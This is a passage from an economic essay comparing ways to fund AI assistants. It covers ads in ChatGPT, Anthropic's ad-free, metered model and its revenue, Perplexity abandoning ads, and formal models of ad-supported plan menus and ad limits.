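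Altman put it more bluntly that month, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots. He said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that OpenAI did that too but also had to reach "billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions" (GMX, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman slams Anthropic*). *Artificial Influence* (Burch, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg has defended Facebook's ads in much the same way, arguing that a service for everyone has to be affordable for everyone and that ads allow it to be free.

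Simo's post also commits OpenAI to five principles:

- Advertising should always support OpenAI's mission and make AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a clear label.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
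- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI also said that during the test it would not show ads to anyone it believed to be under 18, or near topics such as health and politics.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses separate models and code for ads and answers to keep ads out of the answers. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for possible matches. A language model processes the chat and picks candidates, and further checks remove ads that are irrelevant or break the rules. An auction then determines the placement and price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, which makes it similar to Google's. If the ad isn't ready in time, the answer appears without it.

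Information about the conversation therefore reaches the ad system, but nothing from the advertiser should reach the model that writes the answer. Seufert relies on the same separation when he calls corrupted answers a design risk rather than a flaw in the business model. The separation is a good response to the fear that a hotel could buy a recommendation, but it is less reassuring about decisions that affect every answer. For example, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to ask more questions about people's travel plans without any advertiser influencing individual replies.

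The fifth principle also conflicts with Seufert's argument. He values long conversations because each turn reveals more about the user and leaves room for another ad. If OpenAI really does not optimize for time spent, it is giving up some of the revenue he expects.

John Battelle, a journalist who has long written about search, thought the pledges left plenty of room for change. His *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads. In October 2026 OpenAI announced ads with pictures, which would appear first to people generating images. *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that these ads remain distinct from the images users create. The new format is therefore consistent with the pledges, but it also shows how much the ads can change without breaking them.

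### How Altman came round to ads

In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He called ads a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026), and said they put a company's incentives out of line with its users'. He planned for rich people to keep paying so that others could use ChatGPT for free. That December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was considering ads, Axios reported in *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024).

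In March 2025, Thompson told Altman that serving billions of people meant advertising. Altman answered "I hope not", though he was not opposed to ads in principle. He was more excited about charging a lot for an AI software engineer than about making "some number of dimes" from ads. Thompson doubted that most people would pay for software that made them more productive, even if it was clearly worth the money, and Altman replied, "Let's find out."

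He preferred the idea of a fee of around 2% on things people bought after finding them with Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations. OpenAI would earn $8 on a $400 bicycle. If every shop paid the same percentage, none could buy a better position, although OpenAI would earn more from an expensive bicycle than a cheap one. Seufert disagreed with this too, arguing in *Heidegger's caution*, published on Mobile Dev Memo, that personalized ads are a better business for chatbots than such affiliate fees.

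Two months after the interview, OpenAI announced that it was hiring Simo, who had helped build Facebook's highly profitable ads in its mobile news feed. Seufert thought nobody who believed ads were worth a few dimes would choose her for the job. In June Altman said he was "not totally against" ads and rather liked the ones on Instagram, but that altering ChatGPT's output in favour of whoever paid most would destroy trust. On January 16, 2026 he announced a test of ads in ChatGPT on X. He wrote that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay", as quoted in afaqs!'s *OpenAI to test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go tiers*.

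Altman's stated goal of free access stayed the same, but he changed his mind about who should fund it. His objection also narrowed from ads in general to ads that change answers. OpenAI's rules address the narrower objection but not his earlier point about incentives, because a company that sells ads gains when its users talk about shopping, even if every answer is honest. OpenAI's need for money may have mattered as much as any argument. Burch reports that the company lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, about as much as the revenue she reports for the whole year.

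### Paying for an assistant with ads elsewhere

A company can also fund an assistant with ads that appear in its other products, as Meta does. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with Meta AI to improve ad targeting, according to ChatAI's *ChatGPT to Start Showing Sponsored Ads as OpenAI Expands Its Revenue Strategy* (2026). If someone asks Meta AI how to soundproof a nursery, Meta could then show them an ad for a cot on Instagram.

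This arrangement draws Seufert's two dimensions from two products. The assistant detects the user's intent, and the social media feed provides the ad space and a mature auction. Users don't have to click on anything during a conversation. But they get less warning that their questions have a commercial use, because the chat has no sponsored box. The income also counts as advertising revenue from Facebook and Instagram, so it is hard to tell how much the assistant contributed.

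Google can fund Gemini with revenue from ads on its other products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), which is critical of the advertising model, puts ads at 80% to 90% of Google's revenue in a typical year. It describes products such as Gmail and Gemini as ways to collect data and steer people towards those ads. Google therefore doesn't need its AI subscriptions to cover the cost of every free user, and it could wait to put ads in Gemini itself. Two days before OpenAI announced its ad test, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, 2026).

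Advertising already pays for a good deal of free AI use, including in assistants that show no ads. Google can draw on its older advertising business to keep Gemini free and, so far, without ads. Because Google could do this at a loss, its example is not evidence that ads inside an assistant can cover the assistant's costs. OpenAI has no older advertising business, and competition from Gemini limits what it can charge and how many ads it can show before people switch.

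### Users with little to spend

Ads in ChatGPT reach only people who have not bought an ad-free plan, and these may be the people with the least money. Seufert considers this the most reasonable commercial objection to his argument. He replies that refusing to pay for ChatGPT reveals little about what else someone buys. A well-paid nurse with three streaming subscriptions may not want a fourth, yet she still buys holidays and cars. Advertisers can also bid more for customers they recognize, and the system can direct ads to likely buyers, so the audience is still valuable even if some users are unlikely to buy.

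I expect the most enthusiastic subscribers to be somewhat richer than average, but the nurse is surely typical of many free users in wealthy countries.

The reply applies less well to the people OpenAI's access argument is about, because someone who cannot afford $8 a month is also unlikely to buy airline tickets.

Advertising can let better-off users subsidize free services for poorer ones. In the model of Greenwood and colleagues, better-off consumers pay a disproportionate share of the cost of digital advertising, and so of the free services it funds. OpenAI's rollout suggests that richer countries may subsidize others in a similar way. Its $8 plan was on sale in 171 countries by January 2026, but its ads had reached only 89 by October, so OpenAI serves dozens of countries where it earns nothing from advertising to local users. It introduced ads first in the United States, then in Canada,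 Australia and New Zealand. These are all rich countries, though their shared language alone may explain the choice.

But a company that can afford to serve poorer users may still prefer not to. Suppose an assistant has 100 free users who each cost 50 cents a month. Ads bring in $3 from each of 20 well-off users and 10 cents from each of the other 80. Total revenue is $68 and total costs are $50, so the revenue from the 20 covers everyone. But the other 80 bring in only $8 and cost $40, so without them the company's profit would rise from $18 to $50. A company that cared about profit would therefore limit their use, unless it expected them to be worth more later. If it cared only about revenue, it would keep them for the extra $8, unless it could use the same computers to serve users who brought in more.

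An assistant funded by ads can reach fewer people than one with a cheap subscription. If a user costs a dollar a month to serve and his conversations earn only 60 cents from ads, the provider loses money on him, though a $2 subscription would benefit them both. Greenwood and colleagues find a general version of this problem in their model, where advertising pays for too few free media goods. A provider funded by ads earns what advertisers will pay for a user's attention, which may be far less than the service is worth to the user.

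Seufert's conclusion applies to companies that want to maximize revenue, and he does not claim that they would also maximize access. OpenAI says it puts access first, but none of its five principles sets a minimum for the free plan or reserves ad income to pay for it. Even so, free users had a daily message limit when the ads arrived in February and can now send unlimited text messages. Ad income may have made this possible, but a fall in the cost of producing each answer may have done so too.

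## The case for selling AI directly to its users

Seufert wants to put ads in conversations with assistants because people reveal so much in them, and Anthropic gives much the same reason for keeping ads out of Claude. Anthropic's argument is about incentives and leaves open whether users will pay enough to make up for the lost ad revenue. An independent, economic argument for direct sales is that AI can do work, companies already pay for work, and a provider can charge them for each unit of it.

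### Anthropic's objection to ads

In February 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads. The company ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers that advertisers have influenced, and product placements that users did not ask for. It had analysed conversations with Claude and found that "an appreciable portion" concerned sensitive or deeply personal matters, though it gave no figure.

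Anthropic's main example is a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress or habits, based on what might help the user most. If the assistant carries ads, its owner also has an interest in whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Both aims often lead to the same advice, and someone with a worn-out mattress may be glad to hear about a new one. But if the cause is coffee at five in the afternoon, the best advice doesn't involve buying anything. Anthropic thinks users should not have to wonder whether a recommendation has a commercial motive.

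Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answer, as OpenAI says its ads are, because they reward a company for how long people stay and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. There is room for several ads if a user needs eight replies to get the right answer, but only one if the first reply is right. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent, but Anthropic expects such commitments to weaken as revenue targets and product decisions come to depend on ads. It cites the general history of ad-supported products but names no cases. Google's extra ads in AI Mode are consistent with Anthropic's expectation, but they do not prove that the answers got worse.

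Anthropic also argues that an ad-based system could have unpredictable results, because developers do not yet have a good understanding of how the goals they set for a model turn into specific behaviour. This worry is most serious if ad income affects how a company trains its model, and weaker if the company keeps advertising separate from the model, as OpenAI says it does when ChatGPT writes an answer.

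In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that it buys ads itself and that advertising helps people discover products and keeps services such as email free. It also grants that ads users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of the problems. It calls its decision "a choice with tradeoffs", says other AI companies might reasonably decide differently, and promises to explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy.

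The pledge is therefore a policy that Anthropic can change. The company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus never mentions advertising, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty gives its directors grounds to turn down advertising money but does not oblige them to.

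In the announcement, the company also expects Claude to make purchases and bookings for people, as long as the user starts the process. Anthropic does not say whether it would take a commission. If it took the 2% that Altman once favoured, it would earn money when the poor sleeper bought a mattress, and the sleeper would again have reason to wonder whether Claude suggested the mattress because of the commission.

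### How to charge for work

A search engine finds pages, but an AI model can do part of the job itself, such as fixing a program or checking a contract. Employers already know what such jobs cost them. If a programmer costs $80 an hour and would need three hours to fix a bug, the fix is worth up to $240 to the company.

A provider can charge heavy users for the extra work, which search engines never managed to do with the public. Someone who searched Google fifty times as often as her neighbour earned the company more only if advertisers wanted to reach her through those searches. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, may call the model dozens of times to read files, edit them and test the result. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, points out that a customer's spending can therefore grow even if no more people use the product.

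Subscriptions reflect these differences only roughly. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, whether the subscriber is a consultant who saves ten hours a week or a student who asks three questions. Anthropic also sells Max plans at $100 and $200 with higher usage limits, so a consultant who keeps reaching the Pro limit has to decide whether more use is worth another $80 a month.

Businesses can pay per seat, with one seat for each employee who has access. A standard seat on Claude's Team plan costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and a premium seat costs $125, or $100 with annual billing. The number of seats reflects how many people have a use for the product, but it is a poor measure of value if an agent works unattended through the night. The provider would also lose revenue if AI led a company to employ fewer people.

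Charging by the token ties the price to the amount of work the model does, and the customer can choose a more expensive model for harder work. Sacra lists Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, Opus 5.5 at twice those prices, and Fable 5.1 at five times Sonnet's prices.

Many companies pay in more than one of these ways. Take an invented company with 50 employees on Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan, which charges $20 a seat with annual billing and adds usage at API rates. Forty office workers summarize documents with Sonnet 5.5. Ten programmers give bugs to Opus 5.5, and a customer service bot on the company's website runs on Sonnet 5.5. Its bill for a month might be:

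| Item | Use in the month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 50 at $20 | $1,000 |
| Office work | 40 people, each with 5 million tokens read and 500,000 written ($15) | $600 |
| Programming | 600 bugs, each with 2 million tokens read and 50,000 written ($9) | $5,400 |
| Customer service bot | 100,000 replies, each with 3,000 tokens read and 400 written (1 cent) | $1,000 |
| Total | | $8,000 |

The programmers are a fifth of the staff, but their usage makes up two thirds of the bill. With a flat fee, each of them would pay the same as an office worker, who costs $35 a month including the seat. Real customers seem to differ in a similar way, since Rijo reports that Claude Enterprise users who do not write code average less than $75 a month. (Anthropic gives discounts for text that the model reads repeatedly and for work that can wait, so a real bill for the same tokens could be lower.)

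Even token prices follow the amount of computing more closely than its value to the customer. A fix that costs $9 in tokens might prevent a $100,000 breakdown, or it might correct a page that nobody visits. The customer chooses which fixes to request, so it should request only those worth at least $9 to it, and it keeps any value above that.

Better models can also make each job cheaper. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut what customers pay per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer would have to run about two thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in usage far outweighed the cuts.

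### Anthropic's revenue without ads

The best evidence for direct sales is how quickly Anthropic has grown. The figures up to June 2026 come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and the third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
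| 2025 | $4,585 million |
| January to March 2026 | $4,731 million |
| April to June 2026 | $11,555 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16,956 million |

None of this money came from ads. Anthropic's revenue in the first three months of 2026 was higher than in the whole of 2025, although growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when computing costs were 58% of revenue.

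Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted in Willison (2026), the company calculates this measure by multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and monthly subscription income by 12, then adding the two. This calculation assumes that metered customers will keep buying at their latest pace all year, which they have mostly not promised to do.

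Metered use brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from the previous autumn were paying about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. One would expect this if customers can keep handing over more work.

Google's income from licensing search to portals stayed small, but the portals were giving the searches to their visitors for free. Anthropic's customers can use its model to do work they would otherwise pay someone to do, which probably explains much of why they spend more than the portals did.

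### Large customers and programmers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a tiny share of its customers. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 2026 and together provided 74% of revenue. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of the year, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Google's revenue was far less concentrated when it went public.

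Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than its revenue from the previous three months. The company is trying to move businesses onto multiyear contracts with a minimum spend by offering cheaper tokens.

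Anthropic also competes with some of the firms that buy or resell its models. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users.

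Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in programming. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from before the prospectus, put the annual recurring revenue of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at $2.5 billion and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. PitchBook warned that revenue would narrow if this market levelled off or split among specialized tools. The $2.5 billion figure is well out of date and probably leaves out programming tools that other companies build on Claude. Code is unusually easy to charge for because customers can test it, so Anthropic's success with programmers is weaker evidence about work such as marketing plans or legal advice, where mistakes may take months to show.

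There is even less evidence about whether the public will pay. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic gives up little revenue by refusing ads because its audience is so small. OpenAI would give up much more, and it would still have to pay to serve hundreds of millions of people who have shown no wish to subscribe.

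### Why Perplexity gave up ads

Perplexity, which answers questions from web searches and cites its sources, tried ads and stopped. It began testing them in 2024, placing labelled sponsored answers beneath its own. Goodwin reports in *Perplexity stops testing advertising* that the company had phased them out by February 2026 and told the Financial Times it had no plans to bring them back. It left open whether it might return to ads or would "never ever need" them.

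Perplexity's executives said the reason was trust. One told the newspaper that users have to believe they are getting the best possible answer to keep using the product and pay for it, and that with ads "a user would just start doubting everything". The company had always said that ads did not influence its answers, so the concern was that users would suspect they did. Perplexity also takes no cut of purchases made through its shopping features.

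Weak ad sales may have influenced Perplexity's decision as much as concern for users' trust did. EMARKETER's *Perplexity’s retreat from ads marks a split on AI monetization models* reports that Perplexity hired a head of advertising in late 2024 and lost him or her within nine months. The company stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025, when it was struggling to make money from AI search. A business that earns little is easy to give up, and citing trust makes a company look better than admitting failure. The two explanations may also be connected, since a company worried about its users' trust will show few ads and earn little from them.

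When Perplexity dropped ads in February 2026, its executives reported more than 100 million users and about $200 million in annualized revenue. Even if all of that revenue had come from its $20-a-month plan, fewer than 850,000 people, or less than 1% of users, would have been subscribing. Perplexity responded by selling more to its few paying users. It launched Computer, an agent that carries out tasks, that same month and later sold usage credits on top of its most expensive plans, according to Sacra's *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*. In November its chief executive said annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, as reported in Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026). Annualized revenue had grown fivefold in about nine months without ads. Because Computer launched in the month the ads ended, dropping them may have contributed nothing to the increase, but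 the company did not need ads to grow.

### What direct sales reward

Charging users removes the advertiser's influence but introduces other incentives. A provider that charges by the token earns more when its model uses more tokens, whether or not the customer needed them. If Opus 5.5 read 4 million tokens for each bug in the invented company instead of 2 million, the programming bill would rise from $5,400 to $10,200 without any more bugs being fixed. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites the same link between tokens and income as a reason to expect revenue to grow.

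Customers have some protection because they see the bill. Some organizations have already cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Customers can also take their work to a rival, which gives Anthropic a reason to make each task cheaper, as it did with Opus 5.5. But a customer who sees that a fix cost $17 may not know that $9 would have been enough.

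With metered sales, a provider also earns money from uses it forbids. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That share of nine months' revenue is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, which the company has to be willing to lose if it enforces those rules.

A flat fee has nearly the opposite effect. Each answer adds to the provider's costs but not its revenue, so the provider gains by giving shorter answers, using a cheaper model or tightening the usage limit. The most profitable subscriber pays $20 a month and has forgotten about the subscription, and the provider has no financial reason to remind him, or to tell a light user that the free plan would be enough. It wants other subscribers to use the service often enough that they renew, so Anthropic's objection to rewarding return visits also applies to its own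 subscriptions, though less strongly than to a business that earns money from each visit.

According to Wallstreetcn's summary in *Perplexity CEO：AI时代，赚钱不再靠流量，是靠帮用户赚更多*, Perplexity's chief executive thinks an AI company should help millions of users make a lot of money through intensive use, so that they come to rely on the platform, rather than chase a billion users. A user who earns more with the product has a good reason to keep paying, but is also in a weak position when the price goes up.

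Direct sales also give a provider a reason to serve the paying customer, who may not be the person using the AI. For example, the travel company that pays for the traveller's booking helper could instruct the model to favour the hotels that pay it the highest commission. Anthropic's pledge covers conversations with Claude but not products that other companies build on its models, even though metered sales provide most of its revenue.

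People who cannot pay have the most to lose if direct sales are the only source of revenue. A free user of Claude costs Anthropic money and brings in none unless they later subscribe or recommend it to someone who does. The company says it wants to expand access without selling users' attention. It points to its free plan, which runs on smaller models, its discounts for nonprofits, and its training for teachers in more than 60 countries. But without ad revenue to cover the cost, Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to limit free use.

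A cheaper plan would help people who would pay something each month but not $20. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it might consider cheaper plans and regional prices where there was clear demand. OpenAI was already selling an $8 plan and was about to start testing ads on it.

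## The case for combining free plans with ads and paid plans without them

A provider that sells one plan at one price misses out on revenue from its keenest users, who would pay more, and from people who would pay something but less than the price. A free plan with ads earns something from the second group, which includes most of ChatGPT's users. But subscribers may switch to the free plan or demand a lower price to stay, so the combination makes money only if the ads bring in more than the provider loses from those subscribers.

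### Ten users and two plans

Suppose an assistant has ten potential users. One values it at $30 a month, two at $20 and seven at $2. At a price of $30, one person subscribes and monthly revenue is $30. At $2, all ten subscribe and revenue is $20. At $20, three subscribe and revenue is $60, the most that any single price can raise. The other seven go without the assistant, although each would have paid $2.

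Now the provider adds a free plan with ads. If the subscribers had no interest in it, any ad revenue left after the cost of serving free users would be extra profit. If that came to 50 cents a month from each of the seven free users, total profit would rise to $63.50.

A free plan that attracts the seven people who don't subscribe will probably attract some subscribers too. Suppose its ads and weaker model make it worth a quarter as much to everyone as the paid plan. The two subscribers who value the paid plan at $20 will switch, because they gain nothing after paying $20 for it and would get $5 of value from the free plan. The third values the paid plan at $30 and will stay, because a gain of $10 after paying is still better than $7.50 of value from the free plan. If each free user brings in $2 after costs, the provider earns $20 from one subscription and $18 from ads, which is $22 less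 than it earned from three subscriptions.

The provider could keep all three subscribers by cutting the price to $15, which leaves the two as well off as they would be on the free plan. The cut costs the provider $5 per subscription, or $15 in all, so the seven free users have to bring in at least that much between them, or about $2.14 each.

| Monthly ad revenue per free user, after costs | Total if the subscription stays at $20 | Total if the subscription falls to $15 |
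|---|---|---|
| $1 | $29 | $52 |
| $2 | $38 | $59 |
| $3 | $47 | $66 |
| $5 | $65 | $80 |

The provider earned $60 without a free plan, so adding one with ads is more profitable if the ads bring in $3 per free user, but not if they bring in $2. A worse free plan lowers the ad revenue needed. If everyone thinks the free plan is worth only a tenth of the paid one, a $2 discount is enough to keep the subscribers, and the ads need to bring in only 86 cents per free user. A provider can therefore have a reason to keep its free plan poor even if improving it would cost nothing. But people use a poor assistant less and tell it less, which gives the provider fewer good opportunities to show them ads.

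Economists studied a simpler version of this problem in television. *Market Provision of Broadcasting* (2005), by Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate, weighs the nuisance of ads against the programmes they pay for. *Content and Advertising in the Media* (2008), by Martin Peitz and Tommaso Valletti, compares free channels with pay television. A channel has to trade the number of ads against the size of its audience. If it shows four ads an hour to a million people, it sells 4 million ad viewings an hour. If a fifth ad drives away a tenth of the audience, the channel sells 4.5 million, so the ad is worth adding. If a sixth cuts the audience to 700,000, the total falls to 4.2 million, so the channel should stop at five.

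An AI assistant's owner pays for each answer, whereas a television channel spends almost nothing on one more viewer. The owner can also give each plan a different model, usage limit and number of ads, while a channel shows every viewer the same programme. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model these choices about plans together.

### Why a provider may give some people nothing

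In the model of Ji and colleagues, a single provider offers a menu of plans, and each user picks the one that suits her best or none at all. A plan has a quality *q*, an ad load *α* between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum), and a price *T*. Users differ in only one respect, *θ*, which is how much they value quality. It runs from 0 to 1, with users spread evenly along the range. A user's net benefit from a plan is

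*θ* × *q* × (1 − *δα*) − *T*

where *δ* is the share of the service's usefulness that a full load of ads destroys. Ads might do this by making users less willing to rely on an answer or to share the details that a good answer needs.

In the model, each improvement in quality costs the provider more than the last. Higher quality also raises ad revenue, at a rate *λ*, on the theory that a more capable assistant better understands what a user wants to buy. Ads also bring in an amount *r̄* that doesn't depend on quality.

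The provider can't see how much each user values quality, so it has to keep people who would pay a lot from choosing a cheap plan. This makes it costly to improve the cheap plans. Suppose 100 users value a small improvement at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. If the provider improves the plan meant for the 40-cent user, it can charge her 40 cents more. But the improvement is worth 41 cents to the next user up, who could now gain an extra cent by switching down. To keep her on her plan, the provider has to cut its price by a cent. The user above her then needs a cent off too, and so on to the top. The provider gains 40 cents from one user and loses a cent on each of the 60 above her, a net loss of 20 cents.

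Economists call this net figure the user's virtual value. In general it is *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*)) / *f*(*θ*), where *F*(*θ*) is the share of users who value quality less than she does and *f*(*θ*) measures how many users are close to her on the scale. If users are spread evenly, it equals 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for everyone in the bottom half. A provider funded only by subscriptions therefore offers these people nothing, even those who would pay more than their service costs.

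Ads can change this decision. Suppose a full load of ads removes 60% of the improvement's value. The 40-cent user will now pay only 16 cents for it, but the 60 users above her also find it less tempting, so their total discounts fall from 60 cents to 24. The net loss falls from 20 cents to 8. If the improvement also makes her conversations worth 20 cents more to advertisers, the provider gains 12 cents, and it will keep improving her plan until the next improvement costs more than 12 cents to supply.

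### Who gains from the ads and who pays for them

Ji and colleagues plot a case with *δ* = 0.6, *λ* = 0.2 and *r̄* = 0.15. Their formulas divide users into four groups. The table compares what the provider offers each group with what it would offer if it sold only subscriptions.

| Users, from least to most interested in quality | Ads | Quality supplied, compared with subscriptions only | Effect on users |
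|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full load | None in either case | None |
| Next 42% | Full load | Higher | Gain |
| Next 18% | Reduced load | Lower | Lose |
| Top 15% | None | Same | Lose, because they pay more |

The second group includes a quarter of all users who would otherwise have had no useful service. This is strong theoretical support for OpenAI's argument that ads widen access. The lowest group is less realistic, because its members look at the assistant's ads despite getting nothing of value from it.

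The top group's losses are more surprising. These subscribers see no ads and get the same service they would have had if no plan carried ads, but they pay more because ads make the cheaper plans worse alternatives. Suppose a middle plan costs $8 and is worth $8 to the people who buy it, but $16 to a premium subscriber. She would gain $8 by switching to it, so if she values the premium plan at $30, the provider can charge her at most $22. If the provider then adds ads that reduce the middle plan's value by a quarter, the plan is worth $6 to its buyers and $12 to her, and the provider cuts its price to $6. She would now gain only $6 by switching, so the provider can raise the premium price to $24.

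In the ten-user example, by contrast, subscribers paid less once the provider added ads, because the ad-supported free plan gave them an alternative they had not had before. Here, they already had a free plan, and the ads make it worse. ChatGPT had a free plan for years before it had ads, so this case may describe its subscribers better, unless ad money has improved the free plan by more than the ads have worsened it.

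With the values in the table, the model predicts that the price for the most interested user rises by about 5%. Users as a group lose about a sixth of their consumer surplus, because the most interested users lose more than the less interested ones gain. With other values, users as a group can gain. The provider's profit always rises by more than users lose in total, as long as ad revenue stays low enough for the provider to keep an ad-free plan. The total of profit and consumer surplus therefore rises, but it leaves out any benefit to advertisers, and the increase doesn't compensate subscribers who pay more.

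The comparison also assumes that the provider could survive on subscriptions alone. If subscriptions could not cover the fixed costs of data centres and research, subscribers would have no cheaper ad-free menu to go back to, and the alternative to ads might be no service. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the question open, and it matters a good deal for OpenAI, which loses money.

### Limits on ads

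Limiting ads makes each answer more useful but reduces the money that pays for good answers. Ji and colleagues show that users can do best with a limit between no ads and unlimited ads. In their example, a full load of ads destroys 90% of the service's usefulness. Compared with a complete ban, users' total surplus is about 24% lower with no limit and about 18% higher with ads limited to 78% of the full load.

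The limit helps so much here because, without it, ads destroy 90% of the service's usefulness for users who see the full load. At 78% of that load, these users keep about 30% of the usefulness, so their plans become much more useful even though the provider supplies somewhat lower quality. Subscribers also gain, because a decent plan with ads is a credible alternative and the provider has to offer them a better deal to keep them. But as the limit tightens further, the provider stops offering useful service to most users in the bottom half, and over a range of limits the total falls below what a complete ban on ads would give.

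In the four-group example, slightly limiting ads would make users worse off overall. Ji and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some people still get no useful service under unlimited ads, because a limit leaves even more people with none. A regulator would therefore need to know how much harm ads do and how much advertisers pay for better service to tell whether a mild limit would help. The model does not cover limits with other purposes, such as protecting children. US Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in 2026 that would ban chatbot ads aimed at minors.

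### Cheaper computing

In the model, when computing gets cheaper, the provider supplies better answers and shows fewer ads to users on middle plans. Ads take away a share of an answer's usefulness, so they do more damage to a good answer than to a poor one. The provider still wants more profit, so the cut in ads does not come from needing the money less. If costs halved in the case with the four groups, the share of users without ads would grow from 15% to 22%. No user would see more ads or be worse off.

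Total ad revenue can still rise, because the remaining ads appear in better conversations. In an example by Ji and colleagues, where advertisers gain less from each further improvement in quality, halving the cost of computing still raises ad revenue by 3.6%, although no user sees more ads. This agrees with Eric Seufert's view that richer conversations are worth more to advertisers, but it doesn't support his expectation that assistants can make up for lost clicks by showing more ads. The result depends on *λ*, the extra ad revenue that better answers bring in, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

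A very high *λ* would eliminate separate plans. In a version of the model with three groups of users and a fixed limit on quality, the provider first adds a useful free plan as *λ* rises, then merges the two better plans, and finally gives everyone the best available service free with a full load of ads. Google Search works roughly this way. For this to happen, advertisers must be willing to pay more for an improvement in the service than even the keenest user would. That may well be true of hotel searches, but it is hard to believe of coding help.

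### What the menu model leaves out

The provider in the main model has no rivals. In an appendix, Ji and colleagues approximate competition by having the provider give some weight to users' surplus as well as its own profit. Compared with a provider that gives users the same weight but shows no ads, some users with a full load of ads still gain, while those with fewer ads or none still lose. But this provider still has no competitor that could offer a free assistant without ads, as Google and Anthropic do. A premium user who can switch to Claude or Gemini has less reason to worry about how good ChatGPT's cheaper plans are, and OpenAI has less room to raise the price she pays.

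The model also assumes that the users who value quality most lose the most from ads, but real users vary more than that. A well-paid nurse who doesn't want another subscription may hardly notice ads, while a student with no money may hate them. Ji and colleagues say that a model with separate tastes for quality and for avoiding ads still has to be worked out, and it might produce a different set of plans.

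Finally, they chose the values of *δ*, *λ* and *r̄* to illustrate the results rather than estimating them from data on any assistant. The statements they cite from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI about matching ads to conversations make it plausible that better answers raise ad revenue, but do not show by how much. They also assume that ads make an assistant less useful, although experiments on trust have had mixed results. If ads are useful to people, the same plans can still emerge, but the provider captures the extra value by charging more for subscriptions.

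### Deciding one answer at a time

A provider also has to decide which of its answers to a free user should carry an ad. Zhang and colleagues model this decision as a series of rounds. In each round, the user asks a question and the provider answers it with or without an ad. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere.

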